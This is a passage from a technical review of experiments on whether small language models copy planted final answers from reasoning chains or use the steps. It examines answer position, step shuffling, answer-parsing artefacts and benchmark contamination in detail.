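A direct test would give Qwen 2.5-7B the same problems with both endings, keeping the wording and scoring the same. If the followed-wrong rate rose from about 10% to about 60% when the experimenter deleted only "The answer is 72", the missing alternative would explain most of the gap. A third ending, with the correct number also removed from the last step, would show how much that number lowers the followed-wrong rate.

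Until someone runs this test, a low rate in Liu's design should count as evidence that a model can choose the right answer when the chain contains it. It does not show that the model would notice a wrong answer when that is the only answer given after correct steps, as in a chain whose only error is in its last line.

### Moving the correct answer through the chain

To test smooth recency, Liu took chains with at least five steps and put the step containing the answer at five positions, from start to end. He shuffled the other steps five times for each position and averaged the results.

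| Position of the answer step | Qwen2.5-1.5B (300 problems) | Llama-3.2-1B (123) | Gemma-2-2B (315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 61.4% | 66.7% | 58.8% |
| One quarter | 62.5% | 62.1% | 64.3% |
| Halfway | 64.9% | 66.7% | 68.3% |
| Three quarters | 68.5% | 76.7% | 69.1% |
| End | 99.2% | 96.3% | 58.0% |

Qwen's accuracy rose by 37.8 points in all. If every move had helped equally, each would have added about 9.5 points. Instead, the first three moves together added 7.1, and the last added 30.7. Llama's accuracy made a similar jump of 19.6 points on the last move. This rules out a gradual preference for later text as the explanation in these two models.

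The results could also fit a preference that grows steeply over the last few steps. If each step counted several times as much as the one before it, accuracy would also be nearly flat at first and then rise sharply. Liu has no measurement between three quarters of the way through the chain and the end, which are neighbouring positions in a five-step chain. Testing longer chains, with the answer in each of the last few steps in turn, would show whether the model favours only the last step or gives increasing weight to the steps leading up to it.

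When the answer step is not last, the step that replaces it at the end usually contains numbers of its own. If "After readers borrow 30, 60 remain" comes at the end of the library chain, then 60 is the last number, and the model may choose it over 72. The drop in accuracy may come from this later number and not from the answer's distance from the end. In Llama, placing the sentence without a number after the answer lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points, so the distance itself did little harm and the later number probably did more. In Qwen, it lowered accuracy by 22 points, so both may contribute.

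The scores with the answer step at the start of the chain are evidence against strict copying by place. If Qwen always copied the last number, it would have got most of these problems wrong, but it got 61.4% right, compared with 10.6% when it had no chain. Some of the successes may come from another copy of the answer in the shuffled steps, because Liu moved only the last step that contained it. That copy would come last only some of the time, though, so Qwen must often have given the correct number rather than a later one.

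In the full sample, Gemma shows no preference for the end. Its accuracy falls, probably because of the same format problems that lowered its other scores. On the 187 problems that passed Liu's format check, accuracy rose with each move toward the end. Gemma therefore seems to have some preference for later answers, even though it usually doesn't answer with a wrong number placed at the end.

### Moving the wrong answer

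Garcia moved the wrong answer instead of the right one. In 100 problems, he removed the answer statement from the end of the chain and put its content in a header marked "Context:" before the question. Qwen 2.5-7B then followed the wrong answer in 2% of trials, compared with 59% when that answer was at the end of the chain. The model solved 94% of the problems with the wrong number in the header and 93% with the right number.

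Placing the number in a header before the question changes its position and makes it look like background information rather than the conclusion of a solution. The edit also leaves the last calculation at the end of the chain, so the last number is usually correct. A model would therefore ignore the header whether it copied the last number, searched for a conclusion or worked through the steps. The result shows that a wrong number does not mislead this model in every position, but it can't show which of these differences explains why the header didn't.

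When Garcia replaced the answer statement with a neutral sentence, Qwen 2.5-7B scored only 27.3%, which he attributes to the loss of the answer. But the model scored 94% in the test with the wrong header, where the chain also had no answer statement and the header gave no help. The low score therefore probably came from the neutral sentence or from scoring.

In a second test, Garcia placed the answer statement at the start, in the middle or at the end of the chain itself, using 500 problems for each position. He does not name the model.

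| Position of the answer statement | Accuracy with the right answer | Followed-wrong rate with a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 15% | 5% |
| Middle | 53% | 1% |
| End | 94% | 39% |

The model followed wrong answers mainly when they were stated at the end. The low rate at the start is weak evidence that it resisted them, because it also failed on 85% of the problems when the answer stated there was right, and it may have had trouble with the rearranged format. The middle position is more informative. The model solved 53% of the problems when the right answer was stated there, and followed a wrong answer only 1% of the time. This suggests that it took account of whether the answer was right or relied on the steps.

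To separate the content of the last sentence from its position, Garcia replaced the wrong statement at the end of the chain with a sentence that contained no number. The rate at which the model followed the wrong statement fell from 32% to zero in 100 problems. Whether the model relies on content or position, this rate should fall to near zero, because a model is unlikely to repeat a number that the chain doesn't contain. The drop therefore doesn't support Garcia's conclusion that content matters and not position. It shows only that the model took the planted numbers from the chain and would not have made the same errors anyway.

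### Shuffling the steps of arithmetic chains

If a model takes the answer from a particular place, shuffling the steps should hurt performance mainly because it moves the answer. To test this, Liu compared seven conditions: the chain in order, the chain with the words shuffled inside each step, the steps in random order, the steps in reverse order, all the words in random order, all the tokens in random order, and no chain.

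Rearranging the steps preserved 68% to 87% of the chain's benefit. With the steps in random order, Qwen retained 68% of the benefit and Llama 83%. Shuffling the tokens reduced accuracy to about the level without a chain, since shuffling tokens can break a number into pieces and separate them.

The models did better when Liu shuffled the words within each step than when he reversed the order of the steps. He concludes that access to the answer matters and logical order does not. But this comparison can't separate the two factors, because shuffling within steps keeps the answer near the end and the steps in their original order, while reversing the steps does neither.

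In a better comparison, he shuffled all the steps except the one with the answer, which he kept at the end. This recovered 99% of the accuracy that Qwen lost from full shuffling and 93% of what Llama lost. On the 196 Gemma problems that passed the format check, accuracy was 99.0% with the steps in order, 84.7% after full shuffling and 94.9% with the answer kept at the end, a recovery of 71%. Most of the lost accuracy in these models therefore came from moving the answer step. On SVAMP, another set of arithmetic word problems, keeping the answer at the end raised Qwen's and Llama's accuracy by about 9 points over full shuffling, compared with 18 to 30 points on GSM8K.

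This doesn't show that the order of the steps is useless, because the model can still copy 72 from the end. A fairer test would shuffle the steps of a chain that stops before the answer. If accuracy then fell, that would suggest the model uses the order when it has to finish the calculation itself.

### Checking the position numbers

Shuffling also changes the distances between related words, which could affect the model apart from any effect on the argument. Qwen represents distance through rotary position embedding, which rotates each token's internal vectors by an angle that depends on the token's position number. An experimenter can change these numbers without changing the text.

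Liu first stretched all the position numbers by a factor of 2.5 and left the chain in order. The model made no errors on 66 problems. With that sample size, the true error rate could be as high as about 4% or 5%, but this is much less than the damage from shuffling. Greater distances alone are therefore unlikely to explain that damage.

He then crossed the order of the text with the position numbers in 300 problems. The altered numbering had random gaps of one to five between tokens.

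| Text | Normal position numbers | Random gaps |
|---|---|---|
| In order | 100% | 35.7% |
| Steps shuffled | 68.7% | 22.3% |

In the table, random gaps in the position numbers lowered the score more than shuffling the text did, although Liu says that the order of the text has the dominant effect. Shuffling lowered the score by 31.3 points with normal numbering and by about 13 with random gaps, whereas random gaps lowered it by 64.3 points in ordered text and by 46.4 in shuffled text. Liu acknowledges that irregular gaps are unlike anything the model met in training, so their large effect is weak evidence about ordinary shuffling, which keeps the position numbers consecutive. The stretching test is more useful because it changes the distances without making the numbering irregular.

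### Tasks with no number to copy

Liu predicted that shuffling does more harm when there is no number to copy. To test this, he used two kinds of multiple-choice problem from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The logical deduction problems ask for the order of a set of objects, and the others ask who ends up with which object after a series of swaps. Each question has three options, so random guessing gives 33.3%.

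For the swaps, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 88.7% with the steps in order and 58.5% after shuffling, a simple ratio of 66%. Retention is lower once the guessing rate is the baseline:

chance-corrected retention = (shuffled − chance) / (in order − chance).

Qwen's corrected retention is (58.5 − 33.3)/(88.7 − 33.3) = 25.2/55.4, or about 45%. Llama-3.2-1B scored 71.9% in order and 35.9% after shuffling. Its simple ratio is 50%, but its corrected retention is only 2.6/38.6, or about 7%.

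Liu's figures for the ordering problems, 44% for Qwen and 21% for Llama, are simple ratios of shuffled to in-order accuracy. Qwen scored 89.5% in order and 39.5% after shuffling, so its retention corrected for guessing is 6.2/56.2, or 11%. Llama scored 43.1% in order and 9.2% after shuffling. The correction gives a meaningless figure of about −250% for Llama, because the model gained little from the intact chain and fell far below the guessing rate after shuffling. Liu interprets the fall as interference from the shuffled text, but unreadable answers could also push a score below chance if the scoring counts them as wrong. Llama's 43.1% is also far below the 80% Liu required of an intact chain in his other tests, so this case should not count towards the comparison.

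The other three cases support his prediction that shuffling does more harm on these tasks than on GSM8K, but they don't show that the missing number is the reason. Shuffling a series of swaps can change the result, as with "Alice swaps with Bob, then Bob swaps with Claire", but shuffling 15 times 6 and 90 minus 30 doesn't change either calculation. The chain may also end by stating an option letter, which the model can copy. Keeping that statement at the end while shuffling the other steps, as Liu did on GSM8K, would show how much of the loss comes from moving it.

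### Shuffling in much larger models

The three models in *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, which have 32 to 671 billion parameters, tolerate shuffled lines even better. Besides AIME and the science questions, the researchers used CodeElo, a set of problems whose answers are complete programs.

| Model | AIME: in order → shuffled | Science: in order → shuffled | CodeElo: in order → shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
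| OLMo-3.1-32B | 78.0% → 78.0% | 58.1% → 55.6% | 55.9% → 46.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 91.3% → 90.9% | 71.2% → 71.2% | 50.3% → 43.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-671B | 88.7% → 89.7% | 78.8% → 78.8% | 63.5% → 61.0% |

Shuffling lines lowered scores by less than half a point on AIME but by 2.5 to 9.6 points on programming, although the researchers write that the loss is under half a point in all models and subjects. A draft program depends on the order of its lines, and a model can't answer a programming problem by copying one number. Even with the lines shuffled, the models retained 76% to 96% of the chain's benefit on CodeElo.

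On AIME, shuffling lines is a weak test of whether the model copies its answer from a particular place in the chain, because these chains repeat their answers. One published example contains the correct answer, 70, as the result seven times. All seven remain after shuffling, and one may still be near the end. To test whether the order matters when the model has no answer to copy, the researchers hid the correct answer and other parts of the input in GPT-OSS-120B's AIME chains.

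| Hidden or removed | Lines in order | Lines shuffled | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 91.3% | 90.9% | 0.4 |
| Correct answer | 73.3% | 71.3% | 2.0 |
| All letters | 96.0% | 90.6% | 5.4 |
| All letters and correct answer | 68.1% | 51.8% | 16.3 |
| Question and all letters | 92.8% | 54.0% | 38.8 |

With only the answer hidden, shuffling lowered the score by 2 points, which is within the margin of error. A copyable answer is therefore not the main reason this model tolerates shuffling. But with the question and all the words removed, shuffling lowered the score by 38.8 points. The words and the question seem to help the model work out how the lines fit together, and without them it depends on the order. This limits the paper's claim that the order carries almost no information. The order is often unnecessary because other parts of the input carry the same information.

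*Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* also tests planted answers. The researchers inserted the sentence "Thus answer: 123." into GPT-OSS-120B's chains up to three times as often as the correct answer occurred, and accuracy stayed at 91.3%. This is good evidence that the model does not choose the most frequent answer. It is weaker evidence against choosing by place, because the researchers do not report where they inserted the sentences. If the correct answer still came last, a model that copied the last answer would also have kept its accuracy.

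When they also shuffled the lines, adding three false answers for every correct one reduced accuracy from 90.9% to 86.3%. If they inserted the false sentences before shuffling, a chain like the published example would end with 123 about 40% of the time, and a model that copied the last number would have lost far more than 4.6 points. If they inserted them after shuffling, the result could depend on where they put them. Placing one false answer directly before the final answer, once with the correct statement left in and once with it removed, would make the result comparable with those of Liu and Garcia.

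## Rule out artefacts of wording, delimiters and answer parsing

In most of these tests, the planted number came in a sentence such as "Therefore, the answer is 45", a marker then prompted the model to answer, and a script read the reply. Any of these can produce a result that looks like copying. They need different controls, though researchers often call them all parsing problems. The sentence and the marker can change the model's answer, while a faulty script only misrecords it, for example by counting a 72 as a 45.

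### The same number in different words

To test the effect of the sentence's wording, Liu kept the same planted number at the end of the chain and changed the words around it. He used 335 problems for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 227 for Llama-3.2-1B. The table shows his wordings applied to the library problem.

| Planted text | Qwen: planted number | Qwen: correct | Llama: planted number | Llama: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
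| "Therefore, the answer is 45" | 89.3% | 10.7% | 87.7% | 12.3% |
| "But wait, actually it should be 45" | 77.0% | 11.0% | 84.6% | 13.7% |
| "45" alone | 44.8% | 54.9% | 26.0% | 70.9% |
| "Note: 45" | 20.6% | 78.8% | 33.9% | 65.2% |

Qwen gave the planted number more than four times as often after "the answer is" as after "Note:", and Llama more than twice as often. A preference for the latest number can't alone explain these differences, because it would make the four rows nearly the same. Liu concludes that the model needs some sign that the last number is an answer before it copies it.

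That is slightly too strong, because the bare number also had an effect. Qwen gave it as the answer in 45% of trials and Llama in 26%, even though nothing labeled it as an answer and both models got at least 98% of these problems right when nothing followed the chain. Liu treats these rates as low because they are below his 70% threshold, but Qwen still lost nearly half of its correct answers when the bare number was added.

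The effect of "Note: 45" on Qwen is harder to judge. Qwen's accuracy was 78.8% with the note, about the same as with a sentence containing no number (78.2%). The interruption may have caused the errors, and the number may only have determined which wrong answer Qwen gave. The sentence without a number hardly changed Llama's accuracy, but the note reduced it to 65.2%, so in that model the number itself lowered accuracy.

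The results for "it should be 45" show that the models don't need the exact phrase "the answer is". But that sentence is also a correction, and a person who trusted the text would switch to 45 too. The high rates in that row may therefore mean that the models respond to what the sentence claims about the number, rather than just copying the number from a particular position.

A stricter test would put a different number after the labeled answer, for example by ending the library chain with "The answer is 45. Note: 30." A model that copies the last number would answer 30, one that copies the last labeled answer would answer 45, and one that retrieves by meaning would answer 72. Testing several phrases of each kind would also help. With only one phrase per row, the particular wording could explain why "Note:" protected Qwen better than no words at all but protected Llama worse.

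Liu also replaced digits with English words in 335 chains. Accuracy fell by 2.4 percentage points, or about eight problems, and the errors were mostly in chains that spelled out the final answer. He concludes that only the form of the answer matters. The small size of the loss matters at least as much, because a model that answers 72 after reading "seventy-two" can't be copying the token unchanged. He doesn't report how many chains spelled out the answer, so the error rate on those chains could be well above 2.4%.

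### The marker before the answer

A model trained on many GSM8K solutions may have learned to repeat the last number when the four hash signs used in those solutions appear. To test this, Liu invented three markers that he expected to be absent from the training data, combining the words RESULT, FINAL and ANSWER with unusual punctuation. For each marker, he planted a wrong number in 200 problems.

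Qwen gave the planted number in 99.5% of trials with every invented marker, and Llama did so in 90.5% to 100%. With the hash signs, on the same number of problems, the rates were 100% for Qwen and 89% for Llama. If the behaviour depended on the hash signs, it should have weakened with the invented markers, but it didn't. Familiar alternatives such as "Answer:" also made little difference to Qwen, with rates of 96% to 96.5%.

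However, all three invented markers contain a word that prompts for an answer, so the models may have a more general habit of repeating the last stated answer whenever they are prompted for one. A marker without such a word would test this. Combining the markers with the bare number would also be useful, because a bare 45 directly before the hash signs may already look like a stated answer.

### How a script can manufacture copying

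Suppose the library chain ends with "Therefore, the answer is 45" and the model replies "72, not 45". A script that takes the last number records 45, and the model appears to have copied the number that it rejected. Taking the first number fixes this case but fails in others:

| Model's reply | First number | Last number | What a person would record |
|---|---|---|---|
| "72" | 72 | 72 | 72 |
| "72, not 45" | 72 | 45 | 72 |
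| "45 is wrong, it should be 72" | 45 | 72 | 72 |
| "60 + 12" | 60 | 12 | A calculation with no result |
| "1. Six shelves of 15 hold 90 books" | 1 | 90 | No answer |

The problem is worse if the script searches the supplied chain as well as the reply. If the model then writes nothing, the script finds the 45 that the experimenter put in the chain and counts the empty reply as copying. When the chain ends with 72, it counts the empty reply as correct. The script could therefore report a copy contribution close to 100 points for a model that never answered.

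A related problem could affect Liu's analysis of chains that the models wrote themselves, in which even wrong final answers matched the last number in the chain more than 90% of the time. His paper doesn't explain how the script separated the final answer from the chain. If the script took the last number as the answer whenever a model left out the marker, the two would match automatically. The tests with supplied chains are safer, since the marker is already in place and the model can write at most 32 tokens after it.

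Garcia's script first looks for a clean whole number on the opening line and evaluates simple arithmetic if it doesn't find one. It could turn the reply "60 + 12" into 72. This is reasonable for ordinary scoring, but in a test of whether the model can finish a calculation, the script would have done the last step for the model.

A faulty number extractor could not have produced all of his results. On his commonsense problems, whose answers are words, Qwen 2.5-3B followed planted wrong answers in 76% of trials and Qwen 2.5-7B in 66%. Matching words has its own difficulties, though.

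### Stray minus signs

At first, Garcia replaced the answer statements in GSM8K chains with the text "Therefore. Let me verify this computation." With the chains otherwise intact, Phi-3-mini put a minus sign in front of the correct number in 58 of 100 replies, and Qwen 2.5-7B, whose accuracy was 6%, did so in 94.

Corrupting the last third of these chains raised accuracy to 16% in Qwen and from 41% to 53% in Phi-3-mini. Garcia attributes the gain to the corruption disturbing whatever prompted the minus sign, and reports the case as a warning about artificial edits. From the scores alone, a researcher might conclude that faulty final steps help the models reason.

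He treats the minus sign as the model's response to the wording. It could also be a dash at the start of a list item, which a script would read as a minus sign. Checking the raw replies would show which it is.

The sign also affects the followed-wrong rate. Garcia scored two models' replies to chains with forceful wrong answers, first strictly and then ignoring the sign.

| Model | Supplied chain | Measure | Strict | Sign ignored |
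|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-7B (200 problems) | Right answer statement | Accuracy | 65.5% | 99.0% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | No answer statement | Accuracy | 32.0% | 99.0% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | Wrong answer statement | Accuracy | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | Wrong answer statement | Followed-wrong rate | 30.0% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B (500 problems) | Right answer statement | Accuracy | 78.0% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | Wrong answer statement | Accuracy | 2.0% | 2.0% |
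| Mistral-7B | Wrong answer statement | Followed-wrong rate | 95.2% | 98.0% |

Garcia prefers to ignore the sign, because a model that answers −45 after reading 45 has in effect followed the wrong answer. That seems right for problems about books or prices, whose answers are positive. He also points out that accuracy with a wrong answer statement is the same whether or not the sign is ignored. But zero accuracy shows only that the model failed. The followed-wrong rate is the evidence that it copied the wrong answer, and for Qwen that rate depends heavily on whether the sign is ignored.

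He writes that the sign problem affects all conditions equally, but his figures contradict this. Qwen flipped the sign in 67 of 200 replies when the chain stated the right answer, 134 when it stated none and 140 when it stated a wrong one. Removing the answer statement seems to lower the score by 33.5 points under strict scoring, but the score doesn't drop if the sign is ignored.

This casts doubt on the same model's result in the answer-removal test. Its scores there, 65.7% and 27.3%, are close to the strict scores in the table, so minus signs could account for most of the fall. If so, the 76 problems the model solved in both forms may just be the ones where it happened to leave out the sign. He reports no sign-corrected scores for that comparison.

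### Replies that contain no answer

Liu found a different formatting problem when he shuffled the steps of chains that Qwen2.5-1.5B had written. This model tends to write its steps as a numbered list. In 79.6% of the errors after shuffling, it continued the list with "1." and more text instead of giving an answer. A script that takes the first number would record 1 as the answer.

Qwen retained 67.1% of the chain's benefit in this test. If it scored close to 100% with the steps in order, replies that continued the list instead of answering account for about 26 of the 33 points it lost, and it was right about nine times out of ten when it did answer. Liu considers the list continuations consistent with his view that format drives the readout, but they are poor evidence of copying because the model neither copied an answer nor calculated one. He left out Qwen's results for shuffled words because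 of these continuations. Deleting the list numbers before shuffling the steps might have prevented them.

Missing answers may also explain why Gemma-2-2B did so badly with intact chains. Liu describes the 196 problems that passed his format check as those on which the model produced a readable answer. With the steps in order, it got 99.0% of them right. If the description is exact, nearly all of Gemma's failures were unreadable replies rather than wrong numbers.

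*Self-Training Elicits Concise Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) gives some outside support for a parsing problem in these models. It reports that Gemma-2-2B, one of Liu's three models, and Qwen2.5-3B, the model Garcia used most, needed a different parser from the other models tested on MATH.

### Measured error rates

In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) measured how often a rule-based script misjudges replies. They asked 36 models to finish with "Final answer:" and compared the script's verdicts with those of a large language model used as a judge. Eleven people checked a sample, making 3,212 annotations, and agreed with the judge 97.5% of the time. The script's verdict was right for 94.4% of replies on GSM8K but only 73.3% on MATH.

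The errors also varied between models. Across five sets of mathematics problems, the script underestimated accuracy by 11.9 points for the Llama-3 model with 1 billion parameters, 7.0 points for the 3-billion model, 5.4 for the 8-billion model and 30.4 for the 70-billion model. Nearly all of the loss for the largest model came from replies that the script couldn't parse. For Gemma-3 4B, most of the loss came from answers that the script found but failed to match to the reference. Errors this uneven could create a false trend with model size or hide a real one.

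Multiple-choice questions have the same problem. In *ABCD* (2026), the main search pattern found an answer in over 95% of MMLU-Pro replies for most models, but only about 70% to 80% for two DeepSeek models. If no pattern worked, the researchers picked an option at random. Random guesses keep the score from falling to zero, but they hide parsing failures among the ordinary right and wrong answers.

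How much damage these errors do depends on the rate under study. Let t be the true followed-wrong rate, m the share of copied answers that the script misses, and f the share of other replies that it wrongly counts as copied. The measured rate is then

measured rate = t(1 − m) + (1 − t)f.

With m = 0 and f = 0.05, a true rate of 1% becomes about 6%. This increase is as large as the difference Garcia reports between Qwen 2.5-32B and Qwen 2.5-14B with the plain wording. A true rate of 95% would barely change. Errors of this size could not have produced the very high rates in small models, but they matter a great deal for claims that larger models almost never copy.

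General error rates for answer parsing may also understate the errors in these experiments. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) reports a hand check of 500 replies, in which the script had extracted an answer from 98.7%, with 0.9% false positives. The researchers attribute 47% of the failures to replies with several contradictory answers, but this breakdown is very rough because 1.3% of 500 is only six or seven replies. A planted 45 makes such replies more likely. The researchers also excluded unreadable replies from their accuracy scores. Doing so in a copying experiment could remove the cases where the model noticed the conflict.

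### Checks on the script

It is better to report unreadable replies separately. *More Accurate or More Efficient?* (2026) distinguishes correct answers, wrong answers, replies from which the script could not extract an answer, and runs that crashed or timed out. An experimenter who plants answers should also count the planted number separately from other wrong numbers. Qwen's list continuations would then have been counted as failures to answer.

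Running two parsing scripts on the same replies is an easy way to find ambiguous ones. If one takes the first number and the other takes the last, they will disagree about "72, not 45", and a person can then read the reply. Even established tools often disagree. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) describes one checker that rejects right answers over minor differences in boxing or punctuation and another that accepts more of them because it first puts both answers into a standard form. But agreement between scripts doesn't prove that they parsed the answer correctly, since both number rules would read −72 as −72. Scripts can also share assumptions about number formats. The multilingual GSM8K script examined in *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) treats every full stop as a decimal point, so it could read a German 1.200, meaning twelve hundred, as 1.2.

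A language model can serve as the second reader, but it tends to accept wrong answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) compares a language model with a rule-based checker on 500 MATH answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The rule-based checker rejected 52 correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. One of the rejected answers was 0.028672, which the reference gave as a fraction. The language model rejected 81 correct answers and accepted 168 wrong ones.

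Readout experiments produce many short replies, some of them broken, and very short replies are a particular risk with such judges. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), replies consisting of a single symbol or a stock opening phrase raised the average false-positive rate to 80.6% for Llama-3-70B and 14.6% for GPT-4o.

One compromise is to use the judge only on answers that the rules reject. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B did this with a precision of 0.79 and a recall of 0.59, so about a fifth of the answers it accepted were wrong and it missed about two fifths of the right ones. In a copying experiment, it would be safer to ask the judge only to write out the final answer, without showing it the correct or planted number, so that neither can bias its output.

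The experimenter can also avoid reading replies altogether by comparing the probabilities that the model gives to the two answers straight after the marker:

preference = log P(72) − log P(45).

A positive value means that the model gives 72 the higher probability. If a number takes several tokens, its log-probability is the sum over those tokens, so the planted and correct numbers should have the same token count. Experimenters should also report the probabilities themselves, because a model that is about to write "1." or a minus sign may give both numbers a tiny probability, and comparing them then reveals little about what it would answer.

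The experimenter should still read a random sample of replies from every condition, because the sign errors were twice as common without an answer statement as with a correct one. Ten replies would have been enough to notice a fault that affected 94 in 100. Rare faults need a larger sample, and even if 100 replies contain no errors, the true error rate could be as high as about 3%.

### Neutral fillers and leaked answers

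A sentence that replaces the answer can itself affect the result, so one neutral filler is not enough. Garcia tested three fillers on 500 GSM8K problems. Accuracy was 95% with the original answer statement and 75%, 61% and 70% with the fillers. He concludes that the missing answer, not the choice of filler, caused the drop. But accuracy varied by up to 14 points between fillers, more than half the average drop.

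He doesn't name the model, but its question-only accuracy of 6% matches that of Qwen 2.5-3B, which scored 96% in the main answer-removal test. If it is the same model, the results with no stated answer range from 61% to 96%, depending on the filler and other details of the set-up. Experimenters should therefore repeat the whole corruption test with several fillers and report the range.

Chains that are supposed to omit the answer also need to be checked for leaks. Liu searched for the correct answer as a standalone number, so that 172 would not count as 72, and dropped problems in which it survived the edit or appeared before the cut. A few cut chains still ended in a number equal to the correct answer, and excluding them lowered Qwen's and Llama's accuracy by only about one point each. Garcia checked by hand that none of the faulty steps in Hard-v3 revealed the correct answer.

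A search for digits will miss "seventy-two" and "six dozen", and can also miss "1,200" when the reference answer is 1200. The test with spelled-out numbers suggests that a small model can use such words. The experimenter also needs to check whether the planted number appears elsewhere. If the number planted in the library problem is 30, the model may take it from the sentence about borrowing, in the question or in the chain, and the reply will look the same as one copied from the end.

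## Rule out memorised problems and habits from training

Even when a script reads the reply correctly, the number in it may come from the model's training and not from the chain. GSM8K has been public since 2021, so the models in these experiments may have seen its problems and solutions. Training could affect the results in three ways:

| What the model learned | Effect on the library problem | Result it could imitate |
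|---|---|---|
| The answer to this problem | It answers 72 whatever the chain contains | Retrieval by meaning, or resistance to a planted number |
| The usual solution to such problems | It knows to multiply, subtract and add | Use of the steps, or indifference to their order |
| A habit of repeating stated answers | It answers 45 after "the answer is 45" | A general inability to use the steps |

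Memorised answers are a problem for results in which the model stays correct after an edit to its reasoning, because the model may be recalling the answer. They can't explain the high followed-wrong rates in small models, and would tend to lower them, since a model that had memorised the correct answer of 72 would be less likely to follow edited reasoning to 45.

Nwadike and colleagues make a related distinction between two kinds of contamination. Training data can include the test problems themselves or near copies, or they can include many problems of the same kind. A model that has seen three problems like those in GSM8K may have to reason about the fourth, but after 10,000 it may solve the next one by completing a familiar pattern.

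### New numbers in old problems

To test for memorised answers, Liu used GSM-Symbolic, which puts new numbers into templates of GSM8K-style problems. For example, the library might now have 7 shelves of 23 books, with 41 borrowed and 9 returned. The answer would then be 129, so remembering 72 would not help the model.

When Liu shuffled the steps on problems with new numbers, Qwen2.5-1.5B retained 73% of the chain's benefit and Llama-3.2-1B retained 81%, compared with 68% and 83% on GSM8K. Retention should have fallen clearly if the models had tolerated shuffling on GSM8K because they remembered the answers. But the samples were only 74 and 86 problems, which gives margins of error of about 10 and 8 points if the figures are treated as simple proportions, so memory could still have contributed modestly.

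Liu concludes that copying is not an artefact of memorisation. This conclusion is reasonable for memorised answers, but the new problems have the same structure as the old ones. A model that has learned to multiply, subtract and then add in problems like this one could pick out the final result among shuffled steps, whatever the numbers are. The test therefore can't distinguish a model that ignores the order of the steps from one that learned the order in training.

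He also measured copy contributions on 300 problems from SVAMP and found 100 points for Qwen, 99 for Llama and 60 for Gemma-2-2B. He considers Gemma's figure unreliable because the model got only 66.5% right with intact chains. Qwen's 100 points mean that it got nothing right when every number was wrong. It may still have remembered some of the answers, because a model that copies could repeat the wrong final number even if it remembered the right one.

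SVAMP also dates from 2021, so the models had as much opportunity to memorise it as GSM8K. The SVAMP results show that the large copy contributions are not limited to one benchmark, but they do not test the models on unseen problems. The models' low accuracy on GSM8K when given only the question is better evidence that they are not recalling the answers, because there is no wrong number in the prompt that could override a memorised answer.

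### Completing a question from its first part

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) looked for memorised benchmark questions by giving models the first part of each question and checking whether they reproduced the rest exactly. The table shows how often they did so when given the first 60% of the question.

| Benchmark | Questions | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
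|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva Math | 272 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 100 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The Qwen models completed many questions from older benchmarks but none from the two benchmarks released in 2025, after the models came out. This is strong evidence that their training data contained some of the older questions. Some questions are also easier to guess than others. Given 80% of the text, Llama completed 17.8% of MATH-500 but only 5% of LiveMathBench. But differences in how easy the questions are to guess can't easily explain the gap between Qwen and Llama on the same questions.

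*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports a similar pattern in Qwen3, the family that includes two of Garcia's models. When Qwen3 models were given 80% of each question, they often reached the right answer on MATH-500 and AMC 2023, but their accuracy was far lower on AIME 2025.

Contamination varies even among old benchmarks, as the near-zero result on Minerva Math shows, so the MATH-500 figures can't be applied to GSM8K. Wu and colleagues did not include GSM8K in this comparison, and their models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, so we don't know to what extent Qwen2.5-1.5B or 3B memorised GSM8K.

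The results expose a weakness in the question-only check, which could miss a memorised problem if the model needs to write before it can answer. In one example, Qwen2.5-7B received the first 40% of a MATH-500 question, wrote the rest word for word, worked through a solution and gave the correct answer. Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 questions correctly after seeing only 60% of each. Both models could write freely before answering, and they might have failed if they had to answer immediately.

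Garcia supplied chains taken from GSM8K's published solutions, so a model given most of a solution might remember how it ends instead of calculating the result. Such recall could inflate scores on chains with no answer statement. It could also help Qwen 2.5-32B resist planted numbers, even on the 70 problems it could not answer from the question alone.

Garcia's MATH experiment is the most exposed to memorisation. It used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which he describes as a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model that completed over half of the MATH-500 questions. The fine-tuned model scored 1% from the question alone and 54% with a chain whose boxed answer he had replaced. Some of that 54% could come from memory of the published solutions, if his 100 problems were also in the training data.

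Contamination could also distort comparisons between model families. When Liu cut chains off before the answer, Qwen2.5-1.5B gained 29 points over its question-only score and Llama-3.2-1B gained 16. Qwen may be better at finishing the calculation, or it may have memorised more of GSM8K. Repeating the test on GSM-Symbolic would help distinguish these explanations, because a memorised ending would contain the wrong numbers.

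Experimenters could also run the completion test on the problems they use. The first 60% of the library problem ends at "Readers borrow 30 books and". A model could guess that the question will ask how many books remain, but it is unlikely to guess that readers bring back exactly 12, so matching numbers are stronger evidence of memorisation than similar wording. On LiveMathBench, none of the models' continuations matched exactly, but they still scored about 32 out of 100 on ROUGE-L, a measure of shared word sequences.

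### Familiar patterns inside the chain

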